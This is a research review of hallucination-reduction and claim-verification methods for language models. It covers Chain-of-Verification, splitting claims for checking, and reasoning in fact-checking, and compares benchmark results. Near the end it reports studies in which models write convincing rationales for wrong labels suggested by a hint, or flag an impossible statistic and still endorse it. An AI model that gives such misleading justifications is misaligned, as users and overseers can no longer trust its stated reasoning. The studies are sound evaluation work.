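Reasoning can be faithful, meaning that the final answer depends on it, and still be false. When the answer depends more on the sub-answers, errors in them are more likely to change it. An inserted mistake changed about a third of the answers with separate prompts, but only a tenth with a free chain of thought. The study did not count invented facts, so it shows that separate prompts make explanations more faithful, but not that they reduce hallucinations.

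### Separate checks against a source

These methods all rely on the model's memory. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) instead puts the source text into each check. It splits a summary into claims, estimates the probability that the source supports each claim, and multiplies these probabilities. It compares the product with a threshold to decide whether the summary contains a hallucination.

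They tested it on HaluEval, which pairs each document with one faithful summary and one that contains a subtle hallucination. Random guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time.

| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Free chain | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| All claims listed and checked in one response | 63.3% | not tested |
| A separate prompt for each claim | 71.2% | 76.2% |

The ChatGPT results are unusually direct evidence for separate prompts, because the same model scored eight points lower when it did the same steps in one response. With GPT-4, separate prompts scored less than a point higher than a free chain. A stronger model may need less help focusing on one claim at a time, but one comparison on one benchmark isn't enough to establish that.

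George and Stuhlmüller then tried to correct summaries of scientific abstracts. Their system checked each cited sentence separately and gave the model its criticisms of the unsupported ones. For instance, one summary stated that a study had found shorter waiting times for some doctors' patients. The abstract said only that the study investigated the question. After the revisions, the system reported fewer hallucinations per summary for every model:

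| Model | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 45% |
| ChatGPT | 0.93 | 0.74 | 21% |
| Claude 2 | 2.32 | 1.43 | 38% |
| Claude Instant | 2.35 | 1.86 | 21% |

The researchers also checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts. They agreed with all of the "supported" verdicts but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. They therefore estimated that the true number of hallucinations was two thirds of the reported number. For GPT-4, this gives 0.84 before revision and 0.46 after.

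When GPT-4 instead criticised its whole summary at once and then revised it, the number of detected hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13. The starting figure doesn't match the 1.26 in the main comparison, so the size of the difference between the two methods is uncertain.

The reported reductions may also be somewhat overstated. The study used the same kind of check to guide the revisions and to count the remaining errors, so a hallucination missed the first time could easily be missed again. If a third of the flags were false alarms, some revisions probably changed or removed correct statements. The study did not measure how much correct content the revised summaries kept.

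### Tests on later models

Llama 65B wrote short biographies, which left little to lose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, tested factor-and-revise on Llama 3.1 models with prompts that asked for as many specific details as possible. They scored the answers with VeriScore's F1. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model were:

| | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biographies |
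|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| Factor-and-revise | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| Factor-and-revise with retrieved passages | 67.4 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 |
| Retrieved passages only | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |

Checking from memory lowered three of the four scores. The researchers attribute this to shorter answers, which had high precision but left out too many facts. The smaller 8-billion-parameter model did much worse, with its LongFact score falling from 63.1 to 44.1. Giving the model retrieved passages during the check helped, but providing them before it wrote anything helped more in every case.

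GPT-4o, used as the judge, chose the larger model's revised answers over its unrevised ones in only 31% to 39% of comparisons. Language model judges are often biased towards longer answers, and this measure did not correct for length, so readers might still prefer a short, accurate answer.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, ran Chain-of-Verification on nine models, using about 100 questions from each of several data sets. These are some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

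| Model | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8.4 | −10.6 | +9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +7.9 | −5.2 | +9.0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.9 | +8.2 | +16.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.2 | +10.3 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −12.3 |

The largest average gain, almost 19 points, was on the science questions in GPQA. But the average score there without checking was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of the gain may therefore come from clearer formatting of the answers.

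Tie and colleagues also measured how often the method repaired and spoiled answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HotpotQA, it corrected 52.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. If a is the accuracy before checking, c the share of wrong answers corrected and m the share of right answers spoiled, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × m

Claude's accuracy was already 88.3%, so the formula gives a gain of 0.2 points, the same as the measured gain. At these rates, checking would lower the accuracy of a model that already got more than about 89% of the questions right. Checking has to be more reliable to help a more accurate model, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers that could be changed to wrong ones.

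It isn't clear how well this study separated the contexts. The prompt tells the model not to let earlier responses influence its answer, which would be unnecessary if the model couldn't see them. The paper also counts only one model call per question, although the method has four prompts. Yet in one example the model clearly lacked the original problem. When asked whether a cake cost 6 euros, as the problem stated, it replied that it could not verify the price without more context. Hiding the draft is useful, but the model still needs any facts the user supplied when it answers a check question.

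### Costs and side effects

Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy on the MATH questions from 68.5% to 75.0%, using an average of 2,019 tokens compared with 791 for an ordinary answer. A free chain reached 69.5% with 1,804 tokens, only 215 fewer than Chain-of-Verification. The check would use more tokens on a long text with dozens of facts to question.

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* that Chain-of-Verification slightly increased models' creativity, even though it removes unsupported statements. They measured whether programs used techniques absent from human solutions and whether stories avoided repeating phrases. Scores rose by about 2% to 8% in most of the Llama and Qwen tests, and by up to 12.5% for the smallest Llama model. For Mistral 7B on the programming problems, the change ranged from −3% to +2%.

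The researchers suggest that questions push the model to consider more options. For the stories, a simpler explanation may be length. Shorter texts tend to repeat fewer phrases, so the score could rise if the revisions shortened the stories.

### When the model doesn't know

A check from memory can correct an error only if the model has learned a fact that it failed to use in the draft. For example, the model put Clinton on the wrong list but gave the right city when asked directly where she was born.

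If the model has never learned a person's birthday, it may invent one in the draft and another in the check. If it picks at random from 365 dates, the two will match about once in 365 times. A mismatch shows that the model was guessing, so the revision can leave the date out, but neither answer provides the real birthday. This helps explain why the method usually reduces both the number of errors and the number of facts.

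Checking works worst when the model has learned something false, because it repeats the mistake and the repetition looks like confirmation. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of this in engineering, where correct answers often depend on specialised information that changes. Without an outside source, there is a limit to what any number of prompts can add, just as there is with longer thinking.

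Recent work on reasoning problems also suggests that checking is the weak step. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with up to 120 billion parameters. When an outside signal identified the wrong answers, the models looked for their first mistaken step, restarted from just before it, and improved by 15% to 31%. According to the researchers, earlier attempts at self-correction failed largely because models could not tell which answers were wrong.

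The outside signal can be very simple. When Stechly and colleagues had a conventional program check GPT-4's solutions to puzzles and planning problems, repeating the original prompt until the program accepted a solution kept most or all of the gain, without detailed feedback. This works for puzzles because the model can produce a correct solution by trying again. If the model can only guess a person's birthday, even a perfect checker could only reject guesses until the right date came up by chance. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' test on biographies, Perplexity, which could search for missing information, still did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts.

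## When checking the parts beats checking the whole

Splitting gives the verifier easier questions, but also more chances to make a mistake. The early experiments disagreed about whether verdicts improve overall.

### Three results that conflicted

Kamoi and colleagues reported gains in 2023. They had T5 models, which are small by current standards, score claims whole and in parts, and combined the partial scores with the harmonic mean. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a supported claim scores higher than an unsupported one, where 50 is chance level:

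| Test data | T5-Large: whole → parts | T5-3B: whole → parts |
|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 79.2 → 83.3 | 80.2 → 83.2 |
| VitaminC (the 500 longest claims) | 80.2 → 87.2 | 90.6 → 92.8 |
| FRANK (news summaries) | 86.7 → 89.7 | 93.2 → 93.7 |

The smaller model gained more each time. On a fourth set, made of paraphrases, the smaller model improved while the larger one fell from 89.5 to 88.8. Splitting also helped less when the model had more training. It raised T5-3B from 82.0 to 88.0 after training on WiCE alone, but only from 88.2 to 89.7 after extra training on another entailment data set.

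A year later, *MiniCheck* reported almost no effect from the same splitting prompt. The test covered the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, apart from one data set that already consisted of single facts, and a claim passed only if all its parts did. Average balanced accuracy was:

| Verifier | Whole claim | Parts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | 58.8% | −3.3 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% | −1.9 |
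| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 69.1% | +1.2 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% | +1.1 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 72.6% | 72.7% | +0.1 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.7% | 73.2% | +0.5 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 73.3% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% | +0.3 |

The two weakest verifiers lost the most, so a weak verifier does not automatically benefit from checking in steps. The documents came with the claims, so extra searches can't explain the losses.

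Some of the conflict may come from the measures. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the claims, while balanced accuracy also depends on the cut-off. Splitting claims into parts can improve the ranking and still push too many true claims below the 0.5 cut-off, especially when every part has to pass.

The third result came from FELM, where splitting had opposite effects on two models. The original tests scored how well each model found the wrong segments of ChatGPT's answers. With splitting, ChatGPT's F1 rose from 4.9% to 11.8%, while GPT-4's fell from 35.4% to 33.1%. ChatGPT was still a very poor checker, finding 8.3% of the errors, up from 2.9%. GPT-4 found slightly more errors after splitting (25.9%, up from 24.4%), but its precision dropped from 64.0% to 45.8%.

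### A formula for the trade-off

Hu and colleagues proposed a simple model to explain these differences:

gain = A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

A is the verifier's accuracy on inputs of a given complexity. The noise of a single retrieval is e, and E is the combined noise from splitting the claim and retrieving evidence for every part. Splitting raises A but also raises the noise. With e = 0.05 and E = 0.15, two invented verifiers come out on opposite sides:

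| | A(whole) | A(parts) | Accuracy on the whole, after noise | Accuracy with splitting, after noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.68 | +11 points |
| Strong verifier | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.77 | −6 points |

At these noise levels, A(parts) must be about 12% higher than A(whole), in relative terms, for splitting to break even. A verifier that is more than about 89% accurate on whole claims could not gain from splitting even if it judged every part perfectly. An E of 0.15 is not extreme, since three independent searches that each have a 5% chance of spoiling the check have a combined noise of 14%.

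Hu and colleagues measured neither noise term, so their formula can explain a result afterwards but can't predict one. Their explanation is also somewhat circular. They assume that a strong verifier loses accuracy slowly as inputs become more complex, which is nearly the same as assuming that it gains little from simpler ones.

The formula's biggest omission is the step that combines the verdicts. It treats accuracy on a part as if it were accuracy on the whole claim. Kamoi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the right evidence for 100 WiCE claims and 100 sub-claims, and it judged 77% of the claims and 92% of the sub-claims correctly. But WiCE claims have three parts on average, and the chance of judging three independent parts correctly is 0.92³, or 78%, so the advantage of splitting could disappear once the verdicts are combined.

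The formula also counts every spoiled check as a wrong verdict, although a verifier choosing between two labels can be right by luck. It assumes that more searches mean more noise, but a narrow query sometimes finds evidence that a broad one misses. It also uses a single accuracy for both labels, so it can't show when a verifier catches more false claims only by rejecting more true ones.

### Three verifiers on the same texts

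To test the idea, Hu and colleagues ran three verifiers on four data sets, with GPT-4o-mini as the decomposer and a separate search for each part. AlignScore is a small entailment model, the version of MiniCheck had 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini was the third. These are the balanced accuracies on WiCE and FELM:

| | WiCE, AlignScore | WiCE, MiniCheck | FELM, MiniCheck | FELM, GPT-4o-mini |
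|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 54.80% | 80.01% | 56.84% | 65.28% |
| VeriScore split | 52.17% | 74.74% | 58.97% | 67.28% |
| WiCE split | 56.26% | 76.81% | 58.81% | 64.42% |
| FActScore split | 56.87% | 71.11% | 56.29% | 57.86% |

On WiCE, the FActScore prompt helped the weak verifier, AlignScore, by two points and hurt the strong one, MiniCheck, by nine. The loss is much clearer than the gain. The published precision and recall imply 111 supported and 247 unsupported claims, so AlignScore gave nine more correct verdicts out of 358, from a starting point close to chance. MiniCheck caught five more unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 22 more supported ones.

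Whether splitting helped on FELM depends on the measure. Hu and colleagues stress that it raised MiniCheck's F1 from 48.1% to about 68%. This is the F1 for supported answers, and it rose because MiniCheck accepted far more answers, both supported and unsupported. With the FActScore prompt, it accepted 80 of the 99 supported answers, up from 38, but rejected only 27 of the 85 unsupported ones, down from 64. Accepting every answer would give an F1 of 70%. Balanced accuracy is the better guide, and it barely changed.

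GPT-4o-mini became stricter when the same answers were split, accepting 47% of the supported ones, down from 79%. One search result rarely supports all of a long answer, which may be why MiniCheck rejected so many whole answers and fewer split ones. GPT-4o-mini reads the search results together, so it didn't have that problem.

Across all four data sets and three splitting prompts, the number of comparisons in which splitting raised balanced accuracy was:

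| Verifier | GPT-4o-mini as decomposer | Llama 3.1 8B as decomposer |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| MiniCheck | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The left-hand column fits the theory well. In the right-hand column, the weak verifier improved only half the time, presumably because the smaller decomposer made worse splits. There are exceptions for strong verifiers too. On political claims, all three of Llama's splits helped GPT-4o-mini, by up to 3.5 points. Many of the changes are small, and the comparisons share the same texts, so the counts show only a tendency.

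### Longer texts and more parts

If splitting helps by making inputs simpler, it should help more when the input is long. Hu and colleagues lengthened the WiCE claims by adding the sentences that preceded them in the article. They also shortened the FELM answers by having GPT-4o turn each segment into two claims. With MiniCheck as the verifier, splitting changed balanced accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

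| | WiCE claims | WiCE, lengthened | FELM answers | FELM, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole text | 80.0% | 55.5% | 56.8% | 62.9% |
| VeriScore split | −5.3 | +0.1 | +2.1 | −1.3 |
| WiCE split | −3.2 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| FActScore split | −8.9 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −3.1 |

Each change went in the expected direction, but the lengthened texts are a weak test. They kept the original claim's label, even though the added sentences could contain something the evidence doesn't support. Some labels are therefore probably wrong, which may partly explain why accuracy fell almost to chance. The largest gain on these texts is one point.

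A third experiment is more informative. Hu and colleagues joined one to nine single-sentence claims from Bing Chat answers into 3,000 texts, and told GPT-4o to split each text into an exact number of parts. Some of the F1 scores were:

| Sentences in the text | No split | Best result | Parts at the best result | Nine parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 (no split) | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.79 |
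| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 3 or 4 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 6 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence only lowered F1, while splitting a five-sentence text into three or four parts raised it by 0.11. Splitting further, into nine parts, lost some or all of that gain. Scores are comparable only within a row, because longer texts are less often fully correct, which by itself lowers F1 for supported texts.

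Hu and colleagues suggest using no more parts than the text has sentences. This is a sensible starting point, but one dense sentence can hold more facts than three simple ones. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* similarly argues that fixed splitting prompts may work poorly when some inputs contain many more facts than others.

### Do strong verifiers still need splitting?

Tests from 2026 partly support the simple rule that weak verifiers need claims split into parts and strong ones don't, but "strong" is hard to define.

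The clearest new case of a gain has a small verifier. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, introduced HallDetect, which checks a response against its source in four steps:

1. A language model of 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to run on a home computer, copies out up to ten claims from the response.
2. The system divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages.
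3. DeBERTa, an entailment model with 435 million parameters, compares each claim with every passage. The claim's score is its highest probability of support minus its highest probability of contradiction, and the two can come from different passages.
4. The system takes the geometric mean of the scores, but if any claim scores zero or less, it flags the whole response.

The baseline gave the same DeBERTa model the full source and the full response at once. The F1 scores for hallucinated responses were:

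| Data set | Whole response | HallDetect, with three different decomposers |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS (news summaries) | 0.638 | 0.734 to 0.771 |
| TofuEval (dialogue summaries) | 0.286 | 0.333 to 0.362 |
| FalseSum (summaries with planted errors) | 0.465 | 0.678 to 0.731 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical answers) | 0.429 | 0.455 to 0.672 |

HallDetect did better in every comparison, but much of the improvement comes from flagging more responses. For every 100 hallucinated news summaries, the whole-response check caught 52 and raised about 10 false alarms, while HallDetect with its best decomposer caught 96 and raised about 53. If the set had as many faithful summaries as hallucinated ones, balanced accuracy would be about 71% for both. HallDetect would still suit someone whose priority is to avoid missing errors, but a lower cut-off might also have made the whole-response check catch more hallucinations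 and raise more false alarms.

Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't isolate the effect of splitting, because HallDetect also divides the source into passages. The news articles run to 700–800 words and DeBERTa truncates long inputs, so the baseline may not have processed them in full. Oukelmoun and colleagues also did not test HallDetect against MiniCheck, a comparison they call the most important next experiment.

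MiniCheck might narrow the gap. One version, MiniCheck-DBTA, is built on the same DeBERTa architecture, and splitting claims improved it by only 0.1 points, probably because of how it was trained. For its training data, GPT-3.5 split claims into facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all these sentences and other documents that each left one out. A verifier trained on these documents learns to reject a claim if support for even one fact is missing, so the splitting in effect happens once, when the training data is made, instead of at every check.

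Training doesn't remove the problem entirely. In 2026, Magomere and colleagues used MiniCheck as their verifier and found that when a decomposer left several statements joined together, the system tended to accept them on partial evidence. *CREDENCE* describes the same failure in a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, where strong evidence for two of a claim's three assertions can outweigh a contradiction of the third.

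Model size is not a reliable measure of a verifier's strength. In the *TriQua* tests, the smaller Qwen3.5 model scored higher on whole claims than the larger one, so by that measure it was the stronger verifier. Splitting also hurt it more, which is consistent with the rule that splitting hurts stronger verifiers more.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) poses the most serious challenge to the rule. It found that the effect of splitting depended on what the label meant. Each judge compared an answer with a reference answer and chose one of three labels, in a single response. The judges included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, both much stronger than the models in Hu and colleagues' tests. On ASQA and QAMPARI, two sets of questions whose answers have several components, every judge was more accurate when told to judge the answer as a whole than when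 told to split it.

The labels on these sets depend on whether an answer is complete, and splitting an answer can't reveal what is missing from it. Suppose someone asks which fields Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in, and the answer is "physics". The only part of the answer is true. Splitting the reference instead gives a checklist, "physics" and "chemistry", which shows that the answer left out chemistry. On ASQA, this was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than judging the whole answer, which is a large gain for strong models. On QAMPARI, it only came close to the whole-answer judges, whose accuracy was already near the maximum.

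Splitting an answer into parts was competitive with checking it whole for detecting whether it repeated a common misconception, and significantly better for two judges. It also did slightly better for every judge on 60 examples that one of the researchers had labelled by a looser standard of completeness. Which method does better can therefore depend on the labelling standard, even when the answers are the same.

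Some strong systems may also get the benefits of splitting without dividing the claim. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) had models make several attempts at verifying a numerical claim and selected among them. Adding yes-or-no sub-questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some questions led the model to side issues. The separate attempts already covered different aspects of the claim, so the sub-questions had little to add. In Akhter and colleagues' main test, splitting helped only when the evidence was matched to each part.

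The rule therefore holds best when the claims are short, the evidence is supplied, and the verifier already does well on claims of that kind. A verifier can be strong on single sentences but weak on long answers, as MiniCheck was, so anyone choosing a method needs to test it on texts of the length they plan to check, using the same labels.

### What splitting costs

Checking a whole claim takes one model call. Splitting it into n parts and checking each separately takes n + 1 calls, including one to do the splitting, and possibly n searches instead of one. The FActScore prompt split the Bing Chat answers into an average of 58 parts, so checking an answer this way takes about 59 calls and possibly 58 searches. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, splitting lowered balanced accuracy from 54.6% to 49.6%, which is no better than chance.

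The claims in LLM-AggreFact usually had two to four parts. Running GPT-4 on the 13,000 test examples cost $107 without splitting the claims and $212 with splitting, an extra $105 for a 0.3-point gain. MiniCheck-FT5 checked the same examples without splitting for $0.24, and its accuracy was less than a point below GPT-4's. These prices are from 2024, but the cost ratio between whole and split checks should be similar for newer models. *MiniCheck* recommends against splitting claims until it clearly improves accuracy, except when a system needs the parts to search for evidence.

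The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, though. For a response with ten claims, HallDetect runs DeBERTa up to 310 times, but each run takes little compute, and it calls the larger language model only once, to read the short response. A language model that judges the response directly also needs only one call, but it has to read the entire source. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not measure running time, so it isn't clear which is faster.

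Splitting within a single response avoids the extra calls but still uses more tokens. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges*, splitting the reference took 28–29% more tokens than judging the whole answer on ASQA, which seems worthwhile for a gain of at least 12.5 points of accuracy. On QAMPARI, it took 63–69% more tokens and brought no improvement.

A system could save money by checking every claim whole and splitting only the ones it rejects. If most claims are true, few would need the second step. Checking the parts could then overturn false alarms and show what was wrong, but it couldn't catch errors that the first check missed.

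### Finding the part that failed

Checking a claim in parts can show where the problem is, even when it is no more accurate than checking the whole claim. MiniCheck returns only a score, so a user has to work out why a claim was rejected. Running it on the parts gives a separate verdict for each.

Checking the parts of a claim is useful because rejected claims are often partly right. In the WiCE development data, 54.7% of claims are partially supported and only 12.3% are not supported at all, so more than four fifths of the claims that a strict verifier should reject contain something worth keeping. An editor who knows only that a claim failed might delete all of it.

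HallDetect also records which passage led to each verdict. In one worked example, the source reports that a city council approved $4.2 million to extend a light-rail line, and that the mayor expected shorter commutes. The summary gets the money right, but adds that the mayor opposed the plan and that the new stations will have underground parking. The system assigns these scores:

| Claim in the summary | Highest support | Highest contradiction | Score |
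|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan. | 0.93 | 0.04 | +0.89 |
| The mayor opposed the expansion. | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The stations will have underground parking. | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

The second claim contradicts the sentence about the mayor, while nothing in the source mentions parking. A single score for the summary would not separate these errors, which need different fixes. The mayor's position should be corrected, and the claim about parking should be deleted. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not measure how often HallDetect flags the right claim, because their data sets had labels only for whole responses.

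A wrong explanation can also lead an editor who trusts it to change a true sentence. HallDetect's main weakness is that pronouns lose their connection to a name when the system splits the text, which can make a correct claim look contradicted. Two checkers with the same accuracy on whole claims can differ a lot in how often this happens, and measuring it requires labels for the individual parts.

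## Where step-by-step reasoning does not improve the classification of claims

To classify a claim, a verifier has to establish the facts and then turn them into one of the available labels. Let k be the chance that it establishes the facts, b the chance that it then picks the right label, and g the chance of a lucky guess when it lacks the facts. Then

accuracy = k × b + (1 − k) × g

Reasoning mainly improves k. If b and g stay the same, raising k by Δk raises accuracy by Δk × (b − g). Suppose better reasoning raises k from 60% to 80%, and the verifier otherwise guesses among six labels (g = 1/6). If it nearly always picks the right label once it has the facts (b = 95%), accuracy rises by about 16 points. If the boundaries between labels are so much a matter of convention that it picks the right one only half the time (b = 50%), accuracy rises by about 7 points. If the missing fact is neither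 in the evidence nor in what the model has learned, k may not rise at all.

### Political claims with six labels

PolitiFact's ratings combine both difficulties. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. In the basic test, a model received only the claim and the name of whoever made it, then chose one of the six ratings or "not enough information". The standard models had a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3, while guessing evenly among six equally common labels would score about 0.17.

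The researchers compared four reasoning models with standard models from the same developers: o1 and o3-mini with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Where the reasoning model did better, it scored 0.06 higher on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Each pair consists of two different models, not one model with reasoning switched on and off, so other differences in size and training could hide or exaggerate the effect. No claim in the data has "not enough information" as its correct label, so a model that sensibly abstains presumably loses recall. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before.

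Web search made a much larger difference, raising macro F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its responses, so it often had access to the published verdict. The Gemini models did worse with search than without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link for only 14 of 6,137 claims, and Flash Thinking gave none.

Models scored highest when they were given GPT-3.5's summaries of PolitiFact articles. With the three, six or nine best-matching summaries in the prompt, macro F1 rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six best matches for 98% of claims. A program that recognised the right summary and copied its verdict would be correct about 98% of the time without any reasoning.

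DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models received the verdicts along with the evidence. Deleting the verdicts might not have fixed the problem, since the prompt for the summaries asked for each article's main conclusion.

Part of the difficulty comes from the labels. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate on PolitiFact claims when there were only two labels. With six labels, its accuracy ranged from 10% on claims rated True to 47% on claims rated Mostly True. Some labels differ by more than accuracy. PolitiFact rated the claim that all McDonald's fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland False, and the claim that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic" Pants on Fire, the label for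 false claims that are also ridiculous. Reasoning about farmland can show that the first claim is untrue, but not whether an editor would find it ridiculous.

### Sound reasoning with the wrong label

A model can also reach the right conclusion in its reasoning and then output a different label. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* gives the example of a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model had a passage stating that the holiday honours those contributions. It concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but labelled it "supported".

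The system had a rule for catching such mismatches, but the rule could only change the verdict to "not enough information". The same happened with four other claims, and in all five the reasoning had pointed to the correct label. Two of the five claims contain a negation, which may have led the model to label the opposite statement instead of the claim.

In a separate test, the researchers gave identical evidence to ten models from eight families. In 27 of 2,930 judgements, spread over eight of the models, the label contradicted all of the model's confident passage assessments. Those assessments implied the correct label in 19 of the 27 cases. The problem is small, and a developer could fix many of the cases by deriving the label from the assessments.

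Abstentions were far more common. Each model abstained on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims whose correct label was "supported" or "refuted". The smallest Qwen model, with 9 billion parameters, abstained least often, while the 27- and 122-billion-parameter Qwen models abstained on 37 and 28 claims. The models often abstained on the same claims, and 26 claims had abstentions from at least seven of the ten models.

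Some abstentions seem to occur because the model and the annotators applied different standards of proof. In the study's main system, four abstentions concerned stories from satirical or fabricated news sites. The annotators treated the origin as refuting the story, but the model abstained on the grounds that the evidence did not address the event itself. The researchers sorted these cases with Claude's help and call the categories exploratory. An instruction that a satirical origin counts as refutation would give a model the annotators' standard, which longer reasoning would not reveal.

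*Beyond Verdicts* also found that one model can reason better than another without labelling claims more accurately. Its 84 false claims all misrepresent a scientific study, and experts had explained what was wrong with each one. With the full study and a detailed prompt, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B each labelled about three quarters of the claims as incorrect, but GPT-5's reasons matched the experts' for 32.1% of the claims and Qwen3-32B's for only 15.5%.

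Claude Opus 4.7 labelled only 44.6% of the claims as incorrect, although it often gave valid reasons when it did. It gave each claim the same verdict in all three runs, so a vote among them would not have helped.

### A rationale for either label

A written rationale can convincingly support the wrong label. Serafeimidi (2025) tested this in *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, by adding a hint to the prompt that the claim "is considered False", whatever its correct label. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B were given the evidence and judged 350 PolitiFact claims involving numbers.

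With most prompt styles, Llama wrongly gave the suggested label for 38–68% of the claims and GPT-4o-mini for 47–73%. Another language model scored how well the explanations agreed with the evidence, from 1 to 5, and for most prompt styles the average score changed by no more than 0.1 when the hint was present. The explanations therefore seemed about as well grounded as before, even though many more of them defended a wrong label. Some of these errors would have occurred without the hint, and an automatic scorer may overrate fluent text, but a plausible explanation was still weak evidence that the verdict was correct.

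Newer models sometimes notice a problem in their reasoning and then disregard it. In an experiment by Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, a model had to estimate a figure, such as a company's customer retention rate, from four disagreeing sources. One source gave a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, based on 2,400 customers. With a retention rate of 75%, the interval should be about

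2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

wide. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time when asked to review this claim by itself. With all four sources in view, its reasoning questioned the figure in only 15.4% of trials, and in 65% of those it still endorsed the source. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 calls the interval "suspicious" and then decides to give the analysis significant weight.

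Telling the models to think carefully and critically had almost no effect on how much they relied on a source with impossible statistics. Pradhan and Goley measured a source's influence on a scale from 0, where the estimate follows the other sources, to 1, where it follows the source in question. The instruction changed the influence of the source with impossible statistics by between −0.02 and +0.08.

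An explicit instruction to check the statistics lowered the models' trust in the valid figures as well as the impossible ones. The paper calls this blanket scepticism, but that seems too strong for Opus 4.5, whose reliance on the impossible figures fell by 0.24 and on the valid ones by only 0.05. The models were estimating a number rather than choosing a label, but a verifier faces the same problem when one of its sources looks rigorous and is wrong.

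### Different prompts on the same claims

Experiments that vary only the prompt should give a cleaner test of reasoning, though the details of the prompts matter a lot. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (Fontana, Corso and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 prompts on open Llama and Mistral models. In one task, the model read a fact-checker's article and scored the claim from 0 to 100, with scores above 50 counting as true. No style of prompt was best for every model, and adding "Let's think step-by-step" did not consistently help.

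However, even the simplest prompt asked for an explanation before the score, so this was not a comparison with direct answers. The researchers limited responses to 256 tokens. In this task, the median share of unusable responses was 39% for Llama 3 8B and 37% for Mixtral 8x7B, so some of the differences between prompts may reflect formatting.

A small RoBERTa classifier, which writes no reasoning, did better than all the language models. Its F1 on false claims was about 0.95, compared with about 0.9 for the best of them, Llama 3 70B. Fontana and colleagues had trained RoBERTa on claims from the same collection, so it could learn how they converted fact-checkers' ratings into two labels. For example, they counted claims that mixed truth and falsehood as false, a rule that a language model can't derive by reasoning about the claim.

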